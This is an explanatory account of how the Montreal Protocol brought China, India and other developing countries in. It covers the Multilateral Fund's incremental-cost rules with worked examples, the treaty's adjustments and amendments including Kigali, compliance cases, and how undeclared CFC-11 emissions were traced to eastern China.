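China said on 28 June that it intended to join, and India said the same the next day, the Los Angeles Times reported in *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000*. At the closing session, Gandhi said that the amended text met many of developing countries' concerns and that she would recommend it to her government. The Chinese delegate spoke of useful progress and made a similar promise. Earlier in the meeting, the delegate of another country outside the treaty had been more cautious, pointing out that the fund was only a temporary three-year arrangement and that agreement on technology was still uncertain.

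Some accounts treat these statements as signatures. Pfluger says China signed in June 1990 and India the day after. But on 7 August Gandhi told the Rajya Sabha (1990), the upper house of India's parliament, that India was not a signatory and that the government was still considering its position. She also said that the London meeting had "largely accepted" India's stand, and that joining would cost the government nothing because the fund would cover the incremental costs. She conceded that manufacturers and users might face some expense.

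China took almost a year to accede. Its environment agency would administer the fund's projects and stood to gain staff, training and authority over other ministries. Chinese exporters wanted to keep selling to countries inside the treaty. Zhao and Ortolano find that the fund played a key role in the decision, along with China's wish to look like a responsible partner on global environmental problems.

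China deposited its instrument of accession on 14 June 1991. The parties met in Nairobi a few days later, welcomed China's decision and raised the fund's budget to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991). The increase of $40 million was half the extra money they had set aside in London.

India needed another year, mostly for domestic reasons. Two-thirds of its users of these chemicals were small or informal businesses scattered across the country, according to Pfluger, and the government did not know how to find them all, which had to happen before a fund could pay to convert them. Many owners made so little profit that they feared conversion would ruin them. The environment ministry expected the work to be costly and unpopular, and Indian scientists preferred to spend their limited budgets on local pollution. No agency in Delhi wanted the job as much as China's agency did.

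India acceded on 19 June 1992, about six months before the ban on exports to non-parties was due. The London Amendment should have taken effect on 1 January 1992, but too few parties had ratified it by then, as UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* records. It did not enter into force until August, so the guarantees India had bargained for in Articles 5, 10 and 10A did not yet bind anyone when it joined. An interim fund, however, had been paying for projects since 1991.

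## How the Multilateral Fund pays for compliance

The interim fund became permanent at the start of 1993. By 2023 governments had contributed $4.4 billion, and the Fund had paid out $3.6 billion in grants and helped 144 developing countries (Dreyfus, Wei and colleagues, 2023, *Ambitious Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund for Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*). Most of the rules about what it pays for came after London, as its governing committee worked out what "agreed incremental costs" meant for particular factories.

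### From contribution to factory

Every three years, the parties set the Fund's budget after their Technology and Economic Assessment Panel estimates how much money Article 5 parties will need to meet the coming limits. The parties outside Article 5 then divide the new contributions according to the UN scale of assessments, which mostly follows national income, so their shares change as economies grow or shrink.

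If donors agree to contribute $360 million over three years, a country with a 10 per cent share owes $36 million, or $12 million a year. It can provide up to a fifth of its contribution, here $7.2 million, through projects run by its own aid agency. Germany and Japan have done this.

An Executive Committee of seven donors and seven recipients decides how to spend the money. Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean each have two of the recipients' seats. The seventh rotates among these three regions and a fourth, Eastern Europe and Central Asia, according to *Dedicated Multilateral Fund* by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. The agency contrasts this arrangement with the Global Environment Facility, a fund that serves six environmental conventions. The ozone treaty's parties have direct authority over their fund, while members of those conventions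 can give the Facility only broad guidance, which its council turns into rules.

Four international agencies carry out most of the projects. In London, a country that expected to be a large donor wanted the World Bank to finance investments, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) to help prepare them, and UNEP to share information. Another delegation thought the Bank should only advise. The first proposal largely prevailed, and the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) joined the other three in 1992.

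To apply for money, a government first prepares a country programme, which sets out how much of each chemical the country makes and uses, which industries use it, and how those industries will stop using it. The Fund pays for this work and for a small government office, the national ozone unit, to coordinate it. One of the agencies then draws up a proposal with a factory. The Fund's secretariat in Montreal checks the costs and sends the proposal to the Executive Committee, which meets twice a year.

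Once the committee approves the project, UNEP, as the Fund's treasurer, transfers the grant to the agency. The agency pays for equipment and training as the work proceeds. The factory must destroy or disable its old CFC equipment before the project counts as complete. Otherwise it could sell the machines to a competitor, and the country's CFC consumption might not fall.

Many projects are small. At one recent meeting, the committee approved 43 UNIDO projects in 22 countries for $14 million, an average of about $326,000 each, according to Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*.

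### What counts as an incremental cost

The London meeting adopted a provisional list of costs that the Fund could cover, and the parties confirmed it in 1992. It appears in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). The list has three parts:

- Chemical producers can claim the cost of converting a plant, closing it early, or building new capacity for substitutes.
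- Manufacturers that use the chemicals can claim for new equipment, patents, designs, royalties, retraining, adapting technology to local conditions, and higher running costs.
- Owners of existing equipment can get help with early replacement, recycling and reducing leaks.

A project has to use the most cost-effective option, taking the country's industrial strategy into account. Its cost estimate must include each cost only once and deduct any savings. The Executive Committee decides how long the Fund will cover higher running costs in each industry. The factory must then absorb them or pass them on to its customers.

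A hypothetical factory makes 100,000 refrigerators a year. Each one needs 0.2 kilograms of CFC-12 as a coolant and 0.6 kilograms of CFC-11 to blow its insulating foam, so the factory uses 80,000 kilograms of CFCs a year. Both chemicals have an ozone-depletion weight of 1. The factory switches to HFC-134a for cooling and cyclopentane, a flammable hydrocarbon, for the foam.

| Item | Cost ($) |
|---|---|
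| Equipment for charging refrigerators and finding leaks | 350,000 |
| Foam equipment and fire protection | 550,000 |
| Trials, training and technical help | 100,000 |
| Dearer coolant and compressors, $2 per refrigerator for six months | 100,000 |
| Cheaper foam ingredients, $0.50 per refrigerator for six months | −25,000 |
| Incremental cost | 1,075,000 |

The cost per kilogram is:

1,075,000 ÷ 80,000 = $13.44

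In 1995 the Executive Committee set a limit of $13.76 per weighted kilogram for household refrigerator projects, so this project just qualifies. The other limits were $15.21 for commercial refrigeration, $7.83 for rigid polyurethane foam and $4.40 for aerosols.

A smaller factory might need almost the same equipment. If it used 60,000 kilograms a year and its conversion also cost $1,075,000, that would be $17.92 per kilogram. The Fund would pay no more than $825,600, and the owner would have to pay the other $249,400. The limits therefore directed money to large factories, where each dollar removed the most CFCs, but they made conversion harder for the small businesses India was worried about.

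Countries with few factories had the same difficulty, so the committee set aside money for those with low consumption. These countries still consider the funding inadequate. In July 2026 Cuba argued that fixed costs weigh more heavily on them, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). For example, a Pacific island that imports a few tonnes of refrigerant still has to train technicians, inspect imports and report its data.

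Deducting savings can eliminate a grant. Suppose a spray-can factory spends $400,000 on equipment to switch to hydrocarbon propellants, which then save it $300,000 a year. If the calculation includes two years of savings, the incremental cost is −$200,000. By this measure the factory needs no help, but its owner still has to raise $400,000 before any savings arrive. Incremental cost is the difference between spending with and without the switch, so it does not measure whether a business can get a loan.

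### Disputes over what to pay

The list left room for argument about chemical plants that closed early. Suppose a CFC plant earns $2.5 million a year in profit. Its owner might say it would have run for another twenty years and ask for $50 million. A donor might reply that the plant was old and would have lasted only eight more years, which would make the loss $20 million. Neither side can observe how long the plant would have run without the treaty, so the final figure depends on bargaining as well as accounting.

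Technology fees raised a similar problem, because some licences had no market price to check a claim against. An Indian producer reportedly received a quote of $25 million for the technology to make HFC-134a, several times what the Indian side considered fair.

The committee also reduced grants to companies with owners in developed countries. If a multinational owned 20 per cent of the refrigerator factory, the Fund would cover 80 per cent of the cost, or $860,000. Donors did not want to subsidise their own multinationals, which could afford to convert their foreign factories. The expert panel's 2026 estimate still deducted 15 per cent from manufacturing funding to allow for foreign ownership.

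Exports to developed countries could also reduce a factory's grant, and a factory that sold most of its output there got nothing. Converting could be expensive for these factories, but donors could argue that foreign customers would have made them convert anyway.

The most important restriction was that the Fund would not pay to convert CFC equipment installed after 25 July 1995. Without this rule, a company could have built a factory with cheap CFC technology and then asked donors to pay for replacing it. The rule also weakened governments' incentive to raise their 1995–1997 baselines by adding new factories, because their countries would have to pay to convert those factories.

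### Paying for whole industries

Paying for one factory at a time did not guarantee that a country would use fewer CFCs. Suppose three factories each consume 80 tonnes of CFCs a year. The Fund pays one to convert, and the other two expand to 120 tonnes each to take over its customers. According to its records, the project has eliminated 80 tonnes, but the country still consumes 240.

In the late 1990s the committee began to make agreements covering whole industries. Under each agreement, the government accepted a declining annual limit on the industry's production and received a fixed sum in instalments. An agency checked each year's results before the committee released the next payment, and the committee could withhold money if production exceeded the limit.

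China's halon industry was an early case, with an agreement for $62 million in 1997. The committee then used the same approach to close CFC production in China and India.

| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | March 1999 | November 1999 |
| Grant | $150 million | $82 million |
| Production limit for 1999, weighted tonnes | 44,931 | 22,588 |
| Grant per kilogram of that production | $3.34 | $3.63 |
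| Agreed end of production | 2010 | 2010 |
| End of most production | July 2007 | August 2008 |

The combined starting limits equalled about 61 per cent of what all Article 5 countries had produced in 1997. Much of China's money came in annual instalments of $13 million, so donors could still withhold a large sum several years into the agreement. Both countries received smaller additional grants for closing early.

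The grants per kilogram are much lower than the limit for refrigerator factories, but they only compensated chemical producers for closing. The factories and repair shops that bought the CFCs still had to change their equipment, and the Fund paid for much of that separately, so $150 million is not the full cost of ending CFC use in China.

Auditors could check production against purchases of raw materials. A plant makes CFC-11 by reacting carbon tetrachloride with hydrogen fluoride:

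CCl₄ + HF → CCl₃F + HCl

Making a tonne of CFC-11 takes at least 1.12 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride. If a plant reported making 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 but had bought 2,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, an auditor would have to ask where the extra 880 tonnes went. Some might still be in storage or have leaked, but the records would have to account for it.

This method works for known plants, but it can't find a factory that the government has not declared. After the unexplained CFC-11 emissions became known, the committee reduced agreed funding by $252.7 million, Dreyfus and colleagues report. That was more than China's entire grant for closing its CFC plants. The committee could impose such a large penalty because much of the money promised under later agreements was still unpaid.

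Industry agreements also developed into national plans. In 2004 three of the agencies worked with Indonesia to combine its plans for aerosols, solvents, foam and car air conditioners into a single strategy. Governments now use national plans to reduce HFCs, the newest group of controlled substances. The Fund has approved the first stage of these plans for 91 countries at a total cost of $174.5 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

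### The by-product that earned money

In the 1990s the Fund paid many factories to switch from CFCs to HCFCs. This quickly reduced the damage to ozone, but HCFCs were also due to be phased out. The Fund later had to pay to convert some of the same factories again, as Indian officials had feared.

Making HCFC-22, a common coolant, creates a by-product called HFC-23, which traps over 14,000 times as much heat as the same mass of carbon dioxide. From the mid-2000s, a scheme under the Kyoto Protocol let HCFC-22 plants in developing countries earn climate credits by destroying this gas. Each credit represented a tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent, and companies in richer countries could buy credits to help meet their emissions limits.

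A plant could claim credits for up to 30 kilograms of HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22. The scheme used a warming weight of 11,700, so a tonne of HCFC-22 could bring in:

0.03 × 11,700 = 351 credits

At $10 each, the credits were worth $3,510, more than the HCFC-22 usually sold for. Burning the HFC-23 cost a small fraction of this, so operators had reason to keep making HCFC-22 even when demand was weak. To limit the problem, the scheme accepted only plants that had been running for several years before 2005 and capped their claims. But a plant below its cap could still earn more by producing more. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in its carbon market in 2013.

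That year the Executive Committee agreed to pay China up to $385 million to end its production of HCFCs for controlled uses by 2030. The credits made it harder to decide how much to pay owners for closing a plant. If the Fund compensated them for all their lost income, ozone donors would be replacing money that a climate scheme had paid owners to destroy their plants' own pollution. Owners might also take the money and keep making HCFC-22 as a raw material for plastics, which the treaty does not count as production. China agreed that the plants it was paid to close would not switch to this use.

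The Fund now pays directly for measures against HFC-23, and the Ozone Secretariat includes them in the estimate of needs for 2027–2029. It is still unclear how much of the gas escapes. At their meeting in November 2026, the parties asked for more scientific analysis of the gap between reported emissions and those inferred from atmospheric measurements.

### How well the money worked

Elizabeth DeSombre and Joanne Kauffman (1996), in *The Montreal Protocol Multilateral Fund*, called the Fund a "partial success story". They credited it with helping to bring developing countries into the treaty, but found that projects were slow and that governments and agencies argued over which costs to cover. They wrote before the agreements with China and India, when relatively few projects had finished, so their assessment is better evidence about the Fund's difficult start than about its later performance.

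*The Montreal Protocol's multilateral fund and sustainable development* (Luken and Grof, 2006) gives a mostly favourable assessment of the projects' wider economic, social and environmental effects. Luken and Grof both worked for UNIDO, which ran the projects they assessed, so the study was not fully independent. A converted factory may also make better products and have safer working conditions because its equipment is new, whatever chemical it uses.

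By 2023 the Fund had supported conversions or demonstrations at more than 4,500 businesses and trained over 260,000 technicians and 64,000 customs officials. Dreyfus and colleagues calculate that it avoided greenhouse gas emissions at a cost of $0.07 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent:

$3.6 billion ÷ 51 billion tonnes = $0.07

This figure is calculated as if the Fund were responsible for all the avoided emissions, although companies also spent their own money and responded to trade rules and foreign customers. It is also an average over more than thirty years. The same researchers, who were arguing for a larger budget, put the cost of HCFC cuts in 2024–2026 at $1.02 per tonne, almost fifteen times as much. That is still low by the standards of climate policy, but the historical average is a poor guide to the cost of further cuts.

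UNIDO points to factories in Brazil that converted whole product lines at their own expense after the Fund had paid for part of the work. The factories may have learned from the funded work that the technology was worth buying. Or some of them might have converted without a grant, in which case the Fund overestimated the incremental cost.

### The budget agreed in 2026

The Multilateral Fund lists budgets between $450 million and $573 million for every three-year period from 1994 to 2023. The budget then rose to $965 million for 2024–2026. This was a record before adjusting for inflation, but the $455 million the parties approved in 1994 was worth close to $1 billion at 2023 prices.

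The budgets for 1991–2023 add up to about $5.3 billion, but governments had contributed $4.4 billion by May 2023. One reason for the gap is that money left over from one period is counted again in the next period's budget. Another is that some governments did not pay. The Soviet Union had the third-largest share of contributions in the original plan, but Russia and several other successor states paid little or nothing during the economic collapse of the 1990s.

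The expert panel first estimated that developing countries would need $1.282 billion to $1.755 billion for 2027–2029. By the November meeting in Kigali, the estimate was $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The parties agreed on $695 million, about 57 per cent of the low end of that range. This consisted of $360 million in new money and $335 million left over from earlier budgets.

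Donors had argued since July that the estimates were too high. As its instructions required, the panel had priced cuts from each country's baseline instead of its actual consumption. For a country with a baseline of 1,000 tonnes, a limit of 900 and actual consumption of 700, the panel would count a cut of 100 tonnes even though the country had already met its limit. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted estimates based on actual consumption. Australia and the United States said the previous budget had far exceeded what developing countries needed.

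China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon wanted the budget to match the panel's assessment. Countries that have met one limit may still need money to prepare for the next, and a project approved late in one budget period may not spend its grant until the following period. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) called the unspent money a missed opportunity to do more for the climate. A large balance could mean that projects cost less than expected, which would strengthen the donors' case, or that useful projects were waiting for approval, which would strengthen the agency's.

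The United States, the largest contributor, pressed for a lower estimate at the July talks. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not report that any donor threatened to leave the Fund.

The separate trust fund that pays for the treaty's secretariat and meetings showed clearer signs of financial trouble. At the end of April 2026, governments owed it $5.3 million, including $1.6 million from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat (2026). Its expected income for the whole year was $5.4 million. The secretariat's head warned in July that, without changes, the trust fund's cash would fall below the required reserve by 2031.

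## How the treaty kept tightening as it reached every country

The parties kept making the limits stricter, and the Fund has had to pay for meeting them. The 1987 treaty covered eight chemicals and required cuts of no more than half. It now covers about a hundred, and most of them face a complete phase-out. Over the same period, membership rose from about 60 parties in mid-1990 to 168 in the late 1990s and 196 in 2009. None of the governments that joined early left, even though their duties became far heavier than those they had first accepted.

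### Two ways to change the limits

An adjustment changes the limits on chemicals already in the treaty. An amendment adds new chemicals or other duties. *The Ozone Treaties*, which prints the Protocol with its changes up to 2018, gives the rules for both:

| | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Vote needed if consensus fails | Two-thirds, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others | Two-thirds |
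| Whom it binds | All parties | Only parties that ratify it |
| When it takes effect | Six months after the parties receive notice | Ninety days after enough parties ratify |

Because an adjustment binds even the governments that opposed it, it needs support from both donor and developing countries. An amendment can pass without a majority of the donors, but any government that dislikes it can decline to ratify it. By default, an amendment takes effect only after two-thirds of the parties ratify it. Each of the five amendments so far has lowered that threshold to twenty ratifications, so willing countries could start without waiting for the rest.

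A government that can't accept an adjustment has to leave the treaty to escape it. Article 19 lets a party withdraw on a year's notice once it has been subject to the CFC limits for four years. The country would then face the treaty's bans on trade with non-parties.

The parties have always settled these matters by consensus. In July 2026, a dispute over a committee's membership nearly went to a vote, which would have been the first in the treaty's history, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

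Several meetings used both methods at once:

| Meeting | Main additions by amendment | Main changes by adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Ten more CFCs, two solvents, the Multilateral Fund | End of CFCs and halons by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | HCFCs, HBFCs (similar gases containing bromine), the fumigant methyl bromide | End of CFCs by 1996 and halons by 1994 |
| Vienna, 1995 | – | Developing countries' schedules |
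| Montreal, 1997 | Licences for imports and exports | Faster methyl bromide cuts |
| Beijing, 1999 | Bromochloromethane, limits on HCFC production | Smaller allowances for supplying developing countries |
| Montreal, 2007 | – | Earlier end of HCFCs |
| Kigali, 2016 | HFCs | – |
| Quito, 2018 | – | A few more permitted uses of HCFCs |

The phase-out dates in the table are for developed countries. An adjustment can also loosen the rules slightly. The Quito decision, for example, let countries use small remaining quantities of HCFCs for purposes such as making rocket engines and treating burns.

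The parties used both methods together to control HCFCs. Governments first had to ratify an amendment to accept limits on these gases. In 2007 an adjustment moved the developing countries' phase-out from 2040 to 2030, and no government had to ratify the new date. Micronesia, a small island state, had campaigned for the change along with Argentina, Brazil, the European Union and the United States, and the parties agreed to it within about six months. A developing country with a baseline of 1,000 tonnes may now consume 325 tonnes a year. From 2030 to 2040 it may average only 25 tonnes a year, mainly to service old equipment.

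### What the expert panels contribute

Under Article 6, the parties must review the limits at least every four years with the help of expert panels. The Ozone Secretariat's *Synthesis of the 2022 assessment reports of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2023) brings together the work of three:

- The Scientific Assessment Panel studies ozone and the gases that affect it.
- The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies the consequences of ozone loss for health, ecosystems and climate.
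- The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel studies substitutes, their costs and how quickly industries can adopt them.

The treaty requires the parties to base adjustments and amendments on these assessments. Governments that want an earlier deadline can cite findings that ozone is still at risk and that substitutes are ready, while governments that oppose it can use the same reports to argue that an industry needs longer. The parties decided not to ban imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them because of the technology panel's advice on testing.

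The panels can only advise the parties, so a clear finding doesn't guarantee action. In November 2025 the scientific panel reported that chlorine and bromine from controlled long-lived gases were still declining in the lower atmosphere. It also reported that HFC emissions in 2024 had a larger warming effect than emissions of all ozone-depleting substances combined, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 6 November 2025* (2025). The parties had agreed to limit HFCs nine years earlier, but the limits had only just begun to apply to developing countries.

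Between the main assessments, the parties ask for narrower studies. The technology panel's work for 2026 included the Fund's budget, halon supplies and HFC-23 emissions (TEAP, 2026). The next full scientific assessment is due at the end of 2026. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* lists its co-chairs, who come from Britain, the United States and Rwanda.

### Trade bans for each new chemical

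Countries may be tempted to stay out of an amendment that binds only those that ratify it. Article 4(9) addressed this by defining non-parties separately for each substance. A country that had joined the Protocol but not accepted the limits on a particular substance was treated as a non-party for trade in that substance.

A country that had ratified the 1987 treaty and the London Amendment, but not the Copenhagen Amendment, could still buy CFCs and methyl chloroform from other parties. Once the Montreal Amendment of 1997 extended the trade bans to the fumigant methyl bromide, parties to that amendment could no longer sell methyl bromide to such a country. Its farmers would lose those suppliers even though the country remained in good standing for the chemicals it had accepted.

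The Global Atmosphere Division (1993), a British government office, warned governments that parties had to ratify the London Amendment and submit their data by 12 May 1993, or they would count as non-parties for the chemicals the amendment had added.

The rule was weaker where limits came late. The treaty's bans on trade in HCFCs with non-parties date from 2004, but developing countries had no limits on these gases yet. The parties had agreed in 2003 not to treat these countries as non-parties until their limits began, so for several years the bans put little pressure on them to ratify the HCFC amendments.

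By July 2026, 197 of the 198 parties had ratified each of the four amendments adopted between 1990 and 1999, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The trade rule probably helped, but the Fund also offered money to phase out the added chemicals, and the ratification figures don't show how much each contributed.

The last countries to join the Protocol itself were mostly very small or had spent years at war. Afghanistan joined in 2004, and Iraq and the Holy See in 2008. Andorra, San Marino and Timor-Leste followed in 2009, South Sudan in 2012 and Palestine in 2019. Together they had little effect on world consumption, but each time one joined, traders had one fewer place from which they could legally supply the countries still outside the Protocol.

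Countries that joined late also faced the strictest terms. The Protocol took effect for Timor-Leste on 15 December 2009, ninety days after the country acceded. Developing countries had to stop consuming CFCs on 1 January 2010, so Timor-Leste came under a complete ban 17 days after the Protocol took effect there.

### The Kigali Amendment

The phase-out of CFCs and HCFCs led many manufacturers to switch to HFCs, which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs to the treaty in 2009, and the parties agreed to do so in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016. The amendment took effect in January 2019. Full compliance could avoid about 0.3°C to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026).

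The Kigali Amendment weights each HFC by its warming effect relative to carbon dioxide. A tonne of HFC-134a counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of HFC-152a as 124. A factory that replaced HFC-134a with the same weight of HFC-152a would cut its contribution to its country's total by 91 per cent.

The parties again gave developing countries more time, but this time split them into two groups. Group 1 includes China and most other developing countries. Group 2 consists of India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states. Many Group 2 countries are very hot and expected demand for air conditioning to grow quickly.

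| | Most developed countries | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years used for the HFC baseline | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Share of HCFC baseline added | 15% | 65% | 65% |
| Freeze at baseline | – | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut, to 90% of baseline | 2019 | 2029 | 2032 |
| Final limit | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

Russia and a few other former Soviet states have slightly easier terms than other developed countries. Some hot countries can delay their first limits by four years. None had fully used this exemption by the end of 2025, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Looking back on 2025*.

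The baseline includes part of a country's past HCFC allowance because many of its factories still had to give up HCFCs and might need HFCs to replace them. Take a Group 1 country that consumed an average of 10 million tonnes of HFCs in 2020–2022, measured as carbon dioxide. If its HCFC baseline was 8 million tonnes on the same measure, its HFC baseline is:

10 + (0.65 × 8) = 15.2 million tonnes

The freeze lets this country increase its HFC use by 52 per cent. In 2035 its limit will be 70 per cent of the baseline, or 10.64 million tonnes, which is more than it consumed in 2020–2022. It doesn't have to go below its earlier consumption until 2040, when the limit falls to 7.6 million tonnes. These loose early limits made the first commitments easier for governments to accept, but they may do little to reduce HFC use in such a country.

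The amendment also required the Fund to pay agreed incremental costs for HFCs. It extended the trade bans to HFCs, but only from 1 January 2033. Until then, a country that has not ratified the amendment can trade HFCs as freely as one that has, though companies may take the coming bans into account when they choose equipment or suppliers.

China and India still ratified, though they took nearly five years, about as long as India had taken to join the original Protocol. China deposited its acceptance on 17 June 2021, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2021), and India followed a few months later. Neither missed a deadline, because China's freeze was not due until 2024 and India's is not due until 2028.

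In late 2024, when 160 parties had ratified, the head of the Ozone Secretariat called for universal ratification by the amendment's tenth anniversary. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025) records 169 ratifications by November 2025. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026) reports that Madagascar became the 174th party in August 2026. By 18 November the total was 176, so the target had been missed, and 22 had still not ratified (allAfrica lists them).

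Of the 22, Iran, Iraq and Qatar belong to Group 2. An Iranian official blamed his country's delay on damage from American and Israeli attacks, according to the Tehran Times' *MOP38* (2026). Others, such as Yemen, Sudan and Myanmar, have been at war. Monaco and Dominica are tiny markets, and small administrations can take years to ratify a treaty that changes little for them. Ratification has not been slow by the treaty's own standards, since the original Protocol had about as many parties after its first ten years.

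### What happens when a party breaks the limits

Because joining the treaty did not ensure compliance, each party must report its production, imports and exports to the secretariat within nine months of the end of the year. The secretariat compares the figures with the party's limits and passes any problem to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten parties. A government can also report its own difficulties or raise concerns about another party.

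The committee usually asks the country to explain what went wrong and to agree on a plan with yearly targets. It then makes a recommendation to the full meeting of the parties, which can arrange technical or financial help, issue a formal caution, or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in controlled substances.

Russia was the first big test. In 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine told the other parties that they might not be able to end CFC use by the January 1996 deadline. Russia's economy had shrunk severely since the end of the Soviet Union, and there was no money to convert its chemical plants. Because the treaty classed it as a developed country, Russia could not draw on the Multilateral Fund and was supposed to contribute to it.

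Russia asked for several more years. The parties refused to change the deadline, but they did not punish Russia for missing it. In Vienna in December 1995, they asked for a detailed phase-out plan and regular data, and made further international aid depend on progress. They also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals to other former Soviet states, so that its factories could not profit from closures elsewhere. The parties adopted the decision over Russia's objection.

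The money to close Russia's CFC plants came from the Global Environment Facility and from a group of donor governments working through the World Bank. In 1997 Russia's CFC production was still more than a tenth of the developing countries' combined total. It ended in December 2000, nearly five years late. Russia's economic collapse had already cut demand for its CFCs, so the aid and the pressure do not fully explain the shutdown. But a harsher response might have driven a large producer out of the treaty, and would not have paid for closing the plants.

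The parties first suspended a country's trading rights thirty years later. At their November 2025 meeting, they barred all other parties from trading HCFCs with North Korea, in effect treating a member as an outsider for those chemicals. The decision was one of nine on non-compliance, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports. The parties could not agree at that meeting on who should sit on the Implementation Committee, and had to hold an extraordinary meeting the following July to settle it.

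### The CFC-11 that nobody had reported

Atmospheric measurements revealed the undeclared CFC-11 production that raised emissions after 2012. The procedure starts from what governments report, so it could not catch this production.

Scientists can estimate world emissions from changes in the air:

emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount broken down

Scientists became suspicious when the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere began to fall more slowly after 2012, because a slower decline suggests higher emissions. In round numbers, suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and 100,000 tonnes break down each year. If the total falls by 40,000 tonnes in a year, factories and old products must have released 60,000. If it falls by only 26,000, they must have released 74,000. Scientists estimated that world emissions had risen by 11,000 to 17,000 tonnes a year, according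 to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

This calculation could not locate the source. To find it, Rigby and colleagues used frequent air samples from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, as they report in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. CFC-11 levels at both stations jumped whenever polluted air passed overhead, and the jumps grew larger after 2012. They ran computer models with weather data to trace where the polluted air had come from, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

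In the models, CFC-11 emissions from eastern China rose from about 6,400 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to about 13,400 in 2014–2017, mainly in the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That increase of 7,000 tonnes a year, give or take about 3,000, was 40 to 60 per cent of the estimated global rise. Rigby and colleagues concluded that leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not explain it, so someone had to be making and using new CFC-11. Total production was probably larger than the emissions suggest, because foam releases only part of its CFC-11 during manufacture and traps the rest for years.

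China inspected foam manufacturers and closed illegal producers. The parties asked their expert panels to investigate, which led to the WMO's *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (2021), and the Fund's committee cut the money it had promised China. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, some 10,000 tonnes below the 2014–2017 level and probably lower than before the rise began. The timing suggests that exposure and enforcement worked, but no one can say how much each measure contributed. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that emissions of another banned CFC have also fallen.

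The source of the rest of the global increase is harder to locate. Rigby and colleagues found no significant rise in other regions with suitable long-term measurements, but large parts of the world had no stations taking them. The parties are still assessing sites for new stations. A similar gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23 was one of the more contentious subjects at their 2025 meeting, according to IISD.

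The treaty exempts substances used up in making other chemicals, on the assumption that very little escapes. Researchers had put the losses at 0.5 per cent of production, but the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* reports a 2026 estimate of 3.6 per cent. At that rate, these legal emissions could delay the recovery of the ozone layer outside the tropics and polar regions by 6 to 11 years.

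## Which tools brought countries in

By 1993 a country outside the Protocol faced trade bans, while a developing country that joined got extra time to comply and usually money. Because these incentives operated together, it is hard to say how much each contributed. Countries' joining dates give some evidence, and comparing countries that faced different incentives gives better evidence.

### How many countries joined each year

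The count below uses deposit dates from the Dutch Treaty Database and lists successions separately. In a succession, a new state takes over the membership of the country it used to belong to, as Croatia and Slovenia did with Yugoslavia's in 1992. Successions probably had little to do with trade bans or aid, so the last column omits them.

| Year | Deposits | Successions | New members |
|---|---|---|---|
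| 1988 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 1989 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| 1990 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 1991 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1992 | 23 | 2 | 21 |
| 1993 | 34 | 3 | 31 |
| 1994 | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| 1995–2009 | 51 | 2 | 49 |
| 2010–2019 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The database leaves out East Germany, which acceded in January 1989 according to InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties. InforMEA appears to date Ghana's ratification to 1992 instead of 1989, but UNEP listed Ghana among the parties at the London meeting in June 1990, so the earlier date must be right.

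Fewer countries joined in the eighteen months after the London meeting promised money (17) than in the eighteen months before it (28). The drop is smaller relative to the number left to join. About 21 per cent of the UN members outside the treaty at the start of 1989 joined before the meeting, and about 17 per cent of the remainder joined in the eighteen months after it. Governments also needed time to act on what they had won, as China and India did.

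Then 52 countries joined in two years. At least three of them (Namibia, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan) had only just become independent, but that leaves most of the jump unexplained. Half of the 52 joined in the six months around 1 January 1993, when the export ban began and the Fund became permanent. Twelve joined just before that date and fourteen just after. A government that joined in November 1992 might have wanted to keep its supply of CFCs or to get help replacing them, and the date is consistent with either motive. The UN also held its environment conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, and India, Guinea, Indonesia and Israel all deposited their instruments in the last twelve days of that month.

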